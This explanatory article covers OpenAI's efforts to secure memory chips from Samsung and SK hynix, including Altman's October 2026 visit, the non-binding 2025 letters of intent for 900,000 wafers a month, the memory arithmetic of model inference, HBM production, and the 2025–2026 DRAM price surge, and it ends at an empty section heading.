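# Sam Altman's October 2026 meeting with Samsung's leaders and OpenAI's search for memory chips

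## Why AI data centers need so much memory, and who makes it

On 31 October 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, met about 50 senior Samsung executives at a company training center in Yongin, south of Seoul. He then had lunch with Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK hynix competes with Samsung in memory chips. Samsung called its part of the day a seminar on AI and management, and neither company announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. The visit still drew attention because memory was scarce worldwide and OpenAI needed more. Much of the trade press interpreted it the way Tom's Hardware did in its headline, *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM*.

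The memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's fast working memory and what news reports usually mean by "RAM". A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. Computers keep files on slower flash chips or disks instead.

AI data centers do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, chips built for the huge multiplications that make up AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a specialized and expensive form of DRAM, sit next to each accelerator. Bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from or write to its memory each second. For a company serving a chatbot, bandwidth often matters more than how fast the chip can multiply.

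### What memory does while a model answers

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with instructions for combining them with an input. The model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and writes its answer one token at a time.

When a user pastes in a contract and asks a question about it, the accelerator first runs all the tokens of both through the model together. At every layer, the model computes short lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token. When it processes a later token, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, then draws on their values. The accelerator keeps all the keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache.

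The model then generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the accelerator reads the weights from memory layer by layer, along with each layer's cached keys and values for the conversation so far. It therefore has to read the weights roughly 500 times to produce a 500-token answer. The cache saves the accelerator from recomputing the keys and values for the whole contract each time, but it takes up more memory as the conversation grows, because each new token adds its own keys and values.

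Reading all the weights from memory for a single conversation is wasteful, because each weight the accelerator fetches is used in only one multiplication and one addition. A current accelerator could do hundreds of operations in the time the fetch takes, so its arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. Operators therefore process many conversations together in a batch, using each fetched weight for all of them. Batching is a large part of why chatbots are affordable to run. The conversations share the weights, but each needs its own cache (apart from any identical opening text, such as the operator's standing instructions), so adding users to a batch increases the memory needed for caches.

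### The sums for one model

OpenAI does not publish the dimensions of the models behind ChatGPT, so the arithmetic has to use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024 and is far behind the best current models, but its design is simple and Meta published all its dimensions. It has 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, and each layer produces 8 keys and 8 values per token, each a list of 128 numbers.

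Start with the weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, they take up

405 billion × 0.5 bytes = 202.5 gigabytes (GB).

That is already a compressed version. Meta's original release used 16 bits per parameter and needed four times the space.

The cache for one token holds keys and values (hence the 2) for every layer:

2 × 126 layers × 8 × 128 = 258,048 numbers.

At two bytes each, this is about half a megabyte per token. The model accepts conversations of up to 131,072 tokens, or around 100,000 English words. At that length the cache reaches 67.6 GB, a third as much memory as the entire model takes.

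A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators has 2,304 GB of HBM, 288 GB on each. After the model's weights are loaded, about 2,100 GB remain, enough for 31 conversations of the maximum length, or somewhat fewer in practice because the software also needs working space. The same server has room for about 2,000 short chats of 2,000 tokens each. The number of users it can serve therefore depends heavily on what they are doing, and someone feeding in whole books or codebases can displace dozens of people asking short questions.

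Bandwidth sets a second limit, in addition to capacity. Each Blackwell Ultra can read about 8,000 GB per second from its HBM, so the eight together can read 64,000. With a single short chat, the server reads little more than the weights at each step, which takes about 3 milliseconds and allows at most some 300 tokens per second. With 31 full-length conversations, it reads practically everything in memory at each step, which takes 36 milliseconds and gives each user about 28 tokens per second. That is still much faster than anyone reads, but it is slow for an AI agent that may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and code before it has anything to show.

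The 36 milliseconds is capacity divided by bandwidth (288 GB over 8,000 GB per second), so it doesn't depend on what fills the memory. An operator needs more of both. Doubling only the capacity lets the server hold about twice as many long conversations, but each runs at half the speed when the memory is full. Doubling only the bandwidth gives the 31 users their answers twice as fast, but the 32nd still has to wait for a place. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, with the same 288 GB of capacity but a bandwidth of about 22,000 GB per second.

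An old, simple model like Llama overstates the problem. The Chinese lab DeepSeek designed its V3 model, also from 2024, to save memory. V3 keeps a compressed record of 576 numbers per token at each of 61 layers, where Llama keeps 2,048 at each of 126, so the cache for the same long conversation shrinks to about 9 GB. Although V3 has more parameters (671 billion, or 336 GB at 4 bits), the same server could hold 213 long conversations instead of 31. V3 also uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. This helps less in a busy data center, because different tokens in a batch use different parts of the model, so the accelerators still read most of the weights.

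Even with the more memory-efficient design, a million long conversations running at once would fill about 4,700 such servers, which together hold nearly 11 million GB of HBM. Better designs may not reduce the total memory that operators want to buy, because operators can use the freed memory for longer conversations or more users.

### From wafer to stack

HBM and the memory in a PC both start as a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. A factory builds hundreds of identical DRAM chips on each wafer, in hundreds of steps over several months. The industry measures a factory's output in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. OpenAI used this unit when it announced its plans with Samsung and SK in October 2025.

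For a PC, the maker cuts the wafer into chips, packages them one by one, and solders eight or sixteen of them to a small circuit board. This board, called a module, plugs into the motherboard a few centimeters from the processor and exchanges data with it over 64 wires. At a common speed of 5.6 billion bits per second on each wire, a module moves about 45 GB per second. If a desktop computer with two such modules had room for the 4-bit Llama, it would need more than two seconds to read the weights once, which it would have to do for every token.

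HBM takes much more work to make. The maker etches thousands of fine holes through each chip and fills them with copper so that signals can pass vertically. It grinds the silicon thinner than a human hair, then stacks 8, 12 or 16 chips on a base chip that manages data traffic and bonds them together. Another manufacturer usually mounts the finished stacks next to the accelerator on a shared slab of silicon. This makes room for more data wires, because wiring on silicon can be far finer than wiring on a circuit board. Each stack has 1,024 data wires in HBM3E and 2,048 in the next generation, HBM4. Each wire is only modestly faster than one in a PC, but there are so many that one HBM3E stack moves about 1,000 GB per second, over twenty times as much as a PC module. A Blackwell Ultra has eight stacks of 36 GB each, for a total of 288 GB.

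SK hynix has named Nvidia, Google and Amazon's cloud business as companies that chose HBM3E for their accelerators. It also cited forecasts that HBM3E would make up about two thirds of HBM shipments in 2026. OpenAI's own first chip, Jalapeño, is part of the same demand for HBM.

Stacking also raises the chance of failure, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If every layer had a 99% chance of coming out right, a stack of twelve would work only about 89% of the time. HBM chips are also larger than ordinary DRAM chips of the same capacity, partly because the vertical connections take up room. Micron, the third big maker, has told investors that making HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer supply as making the same amount of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers.

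A PC's memory module can't be used as HBM, but the same production lines make both, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) pointed out in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. Manufacturers have to decide which to make on those lines, so data centers and home computers compete for memory.

AI data centers also need conventional DRAM, which is used by the ordinary processors (CPUs) that work alongside accelerators. CPUs feed the accelerators data and run the programs, searches and web browsers that AI agents use. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* described a shift from about one CPU for every four GPUs toward one for one. The research firm Counterpoint puts the current ratio in cloud AI systems at one CPU for every two GPUs, according to the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). In Nvidia's newest racks, which pair Rubin accelerators with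 a CPU called Vera, Counterpoint counted 1.5 terabytes (1,500 GB) of DRAM for each CPU, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. Each CPU accompanies two accelerators with 576 GB of HBM between them, so these racks hold well over twice as much conventional DRAM as HBM.

HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional DRAM grew several times over. Memory has become a large part of the cost of a data center. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash storage together would account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and forecast 68% for 2027. Both percentages reflect soaring prices as well as larger orders.

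### The makers

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM: Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Coverage of Altman's trip included two easily confused figures for the Korean companies, roughly 64% and 83%. TechRadar gave both, while Tom's Hardware led with the higher one.

The lower figure covers all DRAM and comes from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. Its press release *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* put Samsung at 39.4% of revenue and SK hynix at 24.9% in the second quarter of 2026. The higher figure covers only HBM and comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), which put SK hynix at 50% and Samsung at 33% for the same quarter. HBM is a type of DRAM, so adding or averaging the two figures would make no sense. Counterpoint's estimates of the three companies' shares of the whole DRAM market are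 each within about one percentage point of TrendForce's, which is some reassurance about both firms' numbers.

Third-quarter shares of DRAM revenue are now out as well. TrendForce's appear in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

| Share of revenue, 2026 | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, second quarter (TrendForce) | 39.4% | 24.9% | 23.3% |
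| All DRAM, third quarter (TrendForce, in Evertiq) | 37.8% | 28.7% | 20.6% |
| All DRAM, second quarter (Counterpoint Research) | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| All DRAM, third quarter (Counterpoint, in 凤凰网) | 38% | 29% | 21% |
| HBM only, second quarter (Counterpoint Research) | 33% | 50% | 18% |

Samsung and SK hynix together hold about two thirds of the DRAM market, according to TrendForce's newer figures. These are shares of revenue, not of chips sold, so the current rapid price changes can shift them. SK hynix gained almost four percentage points of market share in one quarter, and TrendForce attributed its strong growth to sharp price increases on products for cloud customers.

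The only sizable challenger is the Chinese company CXMT. By Counterpoint Research's count, its share of DRAM revenue rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later, then slipped to 9%. CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM table, where the big three account for the entire market. HBM buyers in 2026 therefore have three suppliers to choose from, and the ranking of those suppliers is changing. SK hynix had 64% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025, and Samsung had 15%. By the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had more than doubled its share, and customers have responded well to its HBM4. Counterpoint expects Samsung to lead the HBM market in 2027.

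## October 2025: OpenAI's letters of intent with Samsung and SK

On 1 October 2025, Altman signed agreements in Seoul with the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK. OpenAI (2025) announced that day that he had also met President Lee Jae-myung at the presidential office, together with Samsung Electronics' executive chairman, Jay Y. Lee, and SK's Chey Tae-won. The agreements were for Stargate, OpenAI's program to build very large AI data centers with partners such as Oracle and SoftBank.

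The heads of four Samsung companies attended the signing at Samsung's headquarters, according to Samsung (2025). Altman and Chey met at SK's headquarters to sign that group's papers, as SK Group (2025) reported. The day produced at least five agreements:

| Korean party | Agreement with OpenAI | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics, Samsung SDS, Samsung C&T, Samsung Heavy Industries | Letter of intent | Memory for Stargate; data centers, including floating ones |
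| Samsung SDS | Reseller partnership | Selling OpenAI's services in Korea |
| SK hynix | Letter of intent | HBM for Stargate |
| SK Telecom | Memorandum of understanding | An AI data center in southwestern Korea |
| Ministry of Science and ICT | Memorandum of understanding | Possible data center sites outside the Seoul area |

A memorandum of understanding, like a letter of intent, records plans and normally creates no duty to carry them out.

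### Data centers on land and at sea

The planned Korean data centers were small. OpenAI would build one with Samsung in Pohang, on the southeast coast, and one with SK in South Jeolla, in the southwest, each with 20 megawatts of capacity, according to Asia News Network's *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea*. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, so each data center could run at most 12,000 GPUs. Stargate's planned capacity of 10 gigawatts is 500 times that of either site.

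Progress on the data centres was slow. In February 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the companies were preparing to start construction in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). SK Telecom told Reuters that its start date was still under review, and Samsung SDS declined to comment. In April SK was still "engaging in discussions with OpenAI", according to SK Telecom's *SK Group Establishes Foundation for AI Collaboration with Vietnam*.

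Samsung C&T, a construction company, and Samsung Heavy Industries, a shipbuilder, agreed to work with OpenAI on floating data centers. Samsung said these need no scarce land, cost less to cool and emit less carbon, but acknowledged that technical complexity had kept them rare. Financial News reported that the two companies have experience building offshore oil facilities and that the first site would probably be outside Korea. Samsung gave no location, size or date for the project in its announcement, but mentioned floating power plants as a further possibility.

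Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, also became the first Korean reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. OpenAI had good reason to want a reseller there, since by its count South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. Samsung and SK also said they would look at using ChatGPT themselves. By September 2026, the head of OpenAI Korea, Harrison Kim, was calling Samsung Electronics one of the largest ChatGPT deployments in the world, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026).

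### 900,000 wafers a month

All three companies used the number 900,000 but described it differently. OpenAI wrote that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Samsung presented the number as a projection of OpenAI's demand, which might reach "up to" that level, and said it would help meet that demand. SK Group described it as demand for HBM specifically. It said SK hynix would set up production capable of meeting that demand, but left the actual volumes to further talks. None of the announcements contained a price, a delivery schedule or a minimum quantity, so the number was a forecast of what OpenAI might eventually want, not an order.

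The companies didn't say when that day would be. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, said OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). Taken literally, that is 75,000 a month, a twelfth of the companies' figure. The Korean newspaper Maeil Business understood him to mean up to 900,000 a month by 2029, according to New Kerala's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI*. He more likely meant a monthly figure, since OpenAI, Samsung and SK all gave one.

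Burch's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026) noted that there was also some confusion about whether the number meant chips or wafers. It can't have meant chips, because one wafer yields more than 400 HBM chips, so 900,000 chips would take only about 2,100 wafers. SK hynix alone could already put about 160,000 wafers a month into HBM, according to Maeil Business figures in TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025).

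The 40% in that title came from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*, which drew on estimates by the research firm TechInsights. DRAM factories had a capacity of 2.07 million wafer starts a month in 2024, and analysts expected 8.7% growth, to about 2.25 million in 2025:

900,000 ÷ 2,250,000 = 40%.

Maeil Business put the share at 60%, which implies a world capacity of only 1.5 million wafers a month. That looks too low, because Burch cites estimates for February 2026 of about 680,000 for Samsung and 620,000 for SK hynix, which would leave only about 200,000 for Micron, CXMT and everyone else.

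Both percentages compare demand in about 2029 with capacity in 2025. If DRAM capacity kept growing by 8.7% a year, it would reach 3.1 million wafers a month in 2029, and OpenAI's share would be 29%. If the wafers were all for HBM, as SK Group's wording suggests, the demand would be more than double the industry's HBM capacity in October 2025.

How many gigabytes this comes to depends on what the makers put on the wafers. Burch's appendix has the chip sizes needed for an estimate. For HBM3E she assumes chips of 3 GB and 121 square millimeters. After losses at the wafer's edge and to defects, a wafer then holds about 1,280 GB. For LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM that Nvidia puts next to its CPUs, she assumes 2 GB on 47 square millimeters, or about 2,400 GB per wafer. The two extremes are:

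- all HBM3E: 900,000 × 1,280 GB = 1.15 billion GB a month;
- all LPDDR5X: 900,000 × 2,400 GB = 2.16 billion GB a month.

The HBM would be enough for 4 million Blackwell Ultra accelerators a month. But Burch's sizes may overstate how much HBM fits on a wafer. If a wafer of HBM holds only a third as much as one of conventional DRAM, roughly Micron's ratio, the total falls to 720 million GB a month, enough for 2.5 million accelerators. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that all 10 gigawatts of Stargate would need four to five million GPUs. On these assumptions, the makers could supply the HBM for the whole program in one to two months.

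It isn't clear in what form OpenAI would receive the memory. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the Korean companies would deliver uncut wafers, leaving open who would turn them into chips and stacks. This seems inconsistent with SK Group's announcement that SK hynix would supply HBM, which is a finished product.

### What a letter of intent binds

Companies sign a letter of intent to record a plan before they have agreed on terms. The commercial part normally isn't binding, so under a typical letter OpenAI could buy nothing and Samsung could sell its whole output to someone else. Some side clauses often do bind, most commonly those on confidentiality, and a letter can also commit the parties to negotiate exclusively for a time. Calling a document a letter of intent doesn't settle whether it binds, because courts look at the wording and at what the parties evidently meant. OpenAI,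 Samsung and SK announced their letters without publishing the texts, so outsiders can't check them. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* describes the letters as containing no enforceable duty to buy or deliver any chips, which fits everything the companies have announced. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, likewise calls the 900,000 figure a production target and not a binding order.

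Such a letter is still useful to both sides. A memory maker has to commit billions to a new factory years before it can sell anything from it, and evidence of a huge future customer helps it make its case to its board, lenders and government. At the time, the Korean government was considering looser regulation to support large semiconductor investments. The buyer joins discussions about products and volumes early, without paying for anything yet. Publicity helps too. The Edge Singapore reported that shares in Samsung and SK hynix rose to their highest in years after the announcement.

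Signing a letter of intent doesn't imply that the customer is short of money. Nvidia and SK Group also signed letters of intent in July 2026, for a partnership covering data centers and memory supply. NVIDIA (2026) valued the partnership at more than $500 billion.

### Could OpenAI use so much memory, or pay for it?

Many people took the 900,000 as memory that OpenAI had already claimed. Industry sources told Maeil Business that Samsung and SK hynix might have to move production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which would make ordinary DRAM scarcer and more expensive. Prices climbed steeply in the following months. The Deep Dive blames the letters for much of this, arguing that the amount was large enough to change what manufacturers made and whom they sold to, even though the letters were non-binding. Its main example, Micron's closure of its consumer brand Crucial in December 2025, is weak because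 Micron cited growing demand from AI data centers in general.

Burch doubted that OpenAI needed so much memory. She estimated that 10 gigawatts of Stargate would take three million Nvidia boards, each with two GPUs and one CPU, and that each board uses the memory from half a wafer. She arrived at 3 million wafers, less than 30% of the 10.8 million that OpenAI would receive in a year at 900,000 a month. But this counts every board twice. Her assumptions imply a need for 1.5 million wafers, or 14% of a year's supply.

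Newer hardware narrows the gap somewhat. Each Vera CPU and its two Rubin accelerators use 1,500 GB of conventional DRAM and 576 GB of HBM, which would take about 1.1 wafers to make at Burch's densities. Three million such sets would need about 3.2 million wafers, which is still less than four months' supply.

Burch suggests, based on this mismatch, that OpenAI might be buying up memory to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. She offers no direct evidence for this, and the mismatch can be explained without it. Her calculation treats 900,000 wafers a month as a quantity OpenAI had contracted to buy. If it was a ceiling on possible demand several years out, as Samsung's wording suggests, then OpenAI was probably considering far more than 10 gigawatts, or nobody had calculated the figure very carefully. The letters also left the suppliers free to sell to others, which would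 make it hard for OpenAI to corner the market.

Money was at least as big a problem. The Korean news agency AJP reported in *Chipmaking Team Korea joins OpenAI's $500 Billion AI initiative* that the two suppliers were prepared to commit up to 8 trillion won ($6 billion) a month, presumably the value of the memory. OpenAI's revenue was still only about $2 billion a month in 2026, according to PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026). PitchBook also counted more than $1.15 trillion in infrastructure obligations to seven companies, including Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia. Samsung and SK hynix are not among the seven, which is consistent with the letters creating no obligation.

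OpenAI might not have to pay for all this memory separately. It already gets a lot of HBM inside the Nvidia accelerators it buys or rents. SK Group said SK hynix would support OpenAI's "GPU procurement strategy", so some of the 900,000 wafers might have gone to an accelerator maker, and OpenAI would have paid for them as part of the accelerators' price.

Altman discussed the deal with Samsung and SK hynix about a week after the signing, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. The interviewer called the deal surprising and asked whether the memory was for AMD's accelerators, which OpenAI had just agreed to buy, or for a chip of OpenAI's own. Altman wouldn't say, but told him "Give us a few months and it'll all make sense" and "we are not as crazy as it seems". He called the whole buildout a company-scale bet and said "We will find out" about whether it was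 the right decision. He expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for it eventually. Until then, OpenAI would help its partners with financing, through plans he said were still in the works.

### Deliveries under the letters

By late 2026, none of the three companies appears to have disclosed any memory deliveries under the letters or any contract replacing them. OpenAI still didn't have enough memory in March 2026. Asked that month about bottlenecks to building AI infrastructure, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered "Right now, it's memory", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026).

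In September, TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) summarized Korean press reports that Samsung supplies the HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. These reports are the closest thing to evidence of a delivery, but they don't establish how much memory is involved or whether it is connected to the 2025 letter. Samsung told Reuters that month that it could not confirm information about customers.

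## How memory ran short, late 2025 to October 2026

The shortage began before OpenAI signed its letters in October 2025, so OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month can't have started it, though the number may well have made other buyers hurry. As late as May 2025, buyers still had more bargaining power than sellers. Nvidia opened talks with the three big makers about memory for 2026, and early prices for HBM3E came out well below those of 2025. Sellers gained the advantage in the third quarter, according to TrendForce research in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding*. Cloud companies were installing AI servers faster than expected, and they began stocking up on DDR5 and planning purchases for 2026 and 2027.

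### Why supply fell behind

Demand for accelerators and for the computers that support them grew at the same time, according to Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory products. He told the chip analyst Ian Cutress, in an interview that appeared in Chinese as 半导体行业观察's *美光高管对存储的最新研判* (2026), that companies had spent heavily on accelerators since ChatGPT appeared, and that people used AI more as models improved and the cost per token fell. He said the same companies had spent too little on the supporting computers and suddenly had to catch up. With new models arriving every three months, he thought nobody could have predicted the surge. TrendForce estimated in August 2026 that the biggest cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 98% that year.

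Memory makers gave HBM priority. In October 2025, SK hynix told analysts that this was "creating constraints in the supply of general-purpose memory chips", according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

The cost is high because HBM needs three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same amount of memory. In June 2026 Manish Bhatia, a Micron executive, said the ratio was more than three to one and rising with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). Micron made the same point in August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers (Tom's Hardware, *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, 2026). On 29 October Samsung told analysts that the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will have larger chips and many more layers of metal wiring, which will push the ratio up again (권, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도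 변수*, on the Korean news site iNews24, 2026). Samsung gave no number, so "more than three to one" is still the best available figure.

To see what this does to supply, suppose the industry puts 100 wafers into ordinary DRAM and gets 100 units of memory from them. It then moves 10 of those wafers to HBM. At three to one, the output becomes

90 + 10 ÷ 3 = 93.3 units,

a fall of 6.7%. In general, moving a fraction *f* of the wafers at a ratio of *r* to 1 costs *f* × (1 − 1/*r*) of the output, so at four to one the loss would be 7.5%. PC and phone makers can't use HBM at all, and for them supply has fallen by the full 10%.

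The percentage loss in supply grows as HBM takes more of the wafers. If 20 of the 100 wafers were already making HBM, the industry would produce 80 units of ordinary DRAM and 6.7 of HBM. Moving another 10 wafers to HBM would then cut total output by 7.7% and ordinary DRAM by 12.5%.

These are losses compared with what the factories could have made. Actual output still grew, but more slowly than demand. SK hynix expected to ship over 20% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025, according to The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025).

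HBM may not have been the main cause of the shortage by 2026. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that DDR5 would be more profitable than HBM3E in the coming year, which gave makers less reason to convert more wafers to HBM. Instead, they favored data centers in general. By March 2026 they were moving capacity to both HBM and ordinary server memory, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). A wafer switched from phone memory to server DDR5 yields roughly as many bits, so the world's total supply barely changes, but phone makers lose that wafer's entire output.

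New factories would solve the problem, only not soon. A maker has to put up the building, fit out the clean room, install and tune hundreds of machines, and then wait months for the first wafers to come through. Samsung told analysts that even a large increase in the industry's investment in 2027 would add little to output in 2028. SK hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju gives a sense of the pace. It began operating in autumn 2025, ahead of schedule, and will reach full capacity only at the end of 2026. Samsung plans to start building a second factory in Taylor, Texas, before the end of 2026 and to begin production there by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). (The first Taylor factory, which had only begun moving in equipment by late October, will make chips designed by other companies. The second may not make memory either, but the timetable would be similar.)

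A lack of money isn't holding the makers back. Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 76.8 trillion it plans to invest in the whole year, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

### How a small gap becomes a large price rise

Even a fall of 6.7% can cause a lot of trouble, because memory buyers have few ways to make do with less. A server full of accelerators can cost millions of dollars and is useless without memory, so its owner will pay several times the old price for memory rather than leave the server idle. A laptop maker can cut the memory in each machine from 16 GB to 8 GB, but every laptop needs some.

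Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Nobody has a reliable figure for DRAM in this boom, so take 0.2 as an illustration: a price 10% higher then reduces purchases by about 2%. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, the price has to rise by a factor of

(amount wanted at the old price ÷ amount available)^(1 ÷ 0.2).

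For the 6.7% cut, this is (100 ÷ 93.3)^5 = 1.41, a price rise of 41%. If demand responded more to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, prices would rise by only 15%.

DRAM prices rose about fivefold in a year. At an elasticity of 0.2, a rise that large would require buyers to want 40% more memory at the old prices than the makers could supply. Shifting a tenth of the wafers to HBM can't cause a shortage that large without a great deal of new demand.

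Fear of a shortage also adds to demand. A company that expects to pay more next quarter, or to get no memory at all, buys extra now, which leaves less for other buyers and worsens the shortage they fear.

### Contract prices since October 2025

Large buyers negotiate DRAM contract prices with the makers, usually every quarter. TrendForce surveys both sides, and its first forecasts for this period were far too low. It first expected ordinary DRAM to rise by 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025. It raised this to 18–23% in late October and to 45–50% by late November, when SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported the new figure. TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%. The actual rise was slightly higher, at 93–98%,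 according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

Prices then rose more slowly, mostly because they were already so high. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) described PC and phone makers as reaching the limit of what they could afford. The latest forecast, for the fourth quarter, is in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The last column of the table multiplies the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges together.

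| Quarter | Change in ordinary DRAM contract prices | Type of figure | Price level (July–September 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | Forecast, November 2025 (SemiMedia) | about 150 |
| January–March 2026 | +93–98% | Result, June 2026 (TrendForce) | about 290 |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | Forecast, March 2026 (TrendForce) | about 460 |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate, October 2026 (Evertiq) | about 530 |
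| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast, October 2026 (Evertiq) | about 600 |

In October TrendForce passed on reports of larger price rises, of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with 20% to come in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). With those rises, DRAM would end 2026 at nearly nine times its mid-2025 price. The 40% looks too high, at least for Samsung, the biggest maker. Its average DRAM price, which includes HBM, rose 20% in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应仍将紧张* (2026).

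Memory buyers don't all pay the same price. Several American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements that limit how much suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Buyers without such agreements are more exposed to price increases.

Memory can remain hard to find even when prices rise more slowly. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. This seems to conflict with Samsung's guidance, two days later, that it would ship 15–20% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. Han wrote from Taipei, where many companies buy chips to build into memory modules for PCs. His sources may have been describing the supply left over for such companies, which can shrink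 while total output grows.

### PCs, phones and consoles

Micron was the first of the three to stop selling memory to the public. On 3 December 2025 it announced that it would close its Crucial brand, which had sold memory modules and solid-state drives to PC owners for 29 years, and end shipments in February 2026. People can still buy modules from companies such as Corsair and Kingston, which package chips from the big makers but have to compete with data centers for them.

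The price rise reached finished PCs after a delay because laptop makers had stocks of older, cheaper memory. In July, TrendForce expected retail prices to rise across the board as the more expensive parts went into new machines. Evertiq reported in October that PC brands were also saving on storage by fitting smaller solid-state drives in mainstream models.

Memory makers are honoring the volumes they promised PC companies for 2026, but supply could shrink in 2027 as capacity moves to servers, according to TrendForce findings reported by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. PC companies are therefore buying heavily now, despite weak sales.

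The average price of LPDDR4X, an older low-power DRAM common in cheaper phones, rose by at least 70–75% in the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce estimated in *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). Samsung pushed for one large increase, and SK hynix preferred several smaller ones.

Rising memory prices raise the cost of cheap phones most because memory makes up more of their cost. A 70% rise adds 10.5% to the cost of a budget phone if memory accounts for 15% of that cost, but 3.5% to the cost of an expensive phone if memory accounts for 5%. Counterpoint also sees buyers in emerging markets as the most exposed, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). By October phone production was shrinking. 蘇 explained that phone makers still didn't have plenty of memory because suppliers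 kept moving the capacity elsewhere.

Game consoles use yet another type of memory, GDDR6, a fast DRAM designed for graphics. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X each contain 16 GB of it. Suppliers are cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving the market, and the price was still rising in October. Console makers can't easily switch to another type, because each console's main processor works only with the memory it was designed to use. They can pay more for GDDR6, raise console prices or make fewer consoles.

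Televisions and set-top boxes use older DRAM, which the big makers are also abandoning. Taiwanese companies have been making more DDR4, but in July TrendForce judged that this would not make up for the big makers' cuts.

### "Sold out": the suppliers in late October 2026

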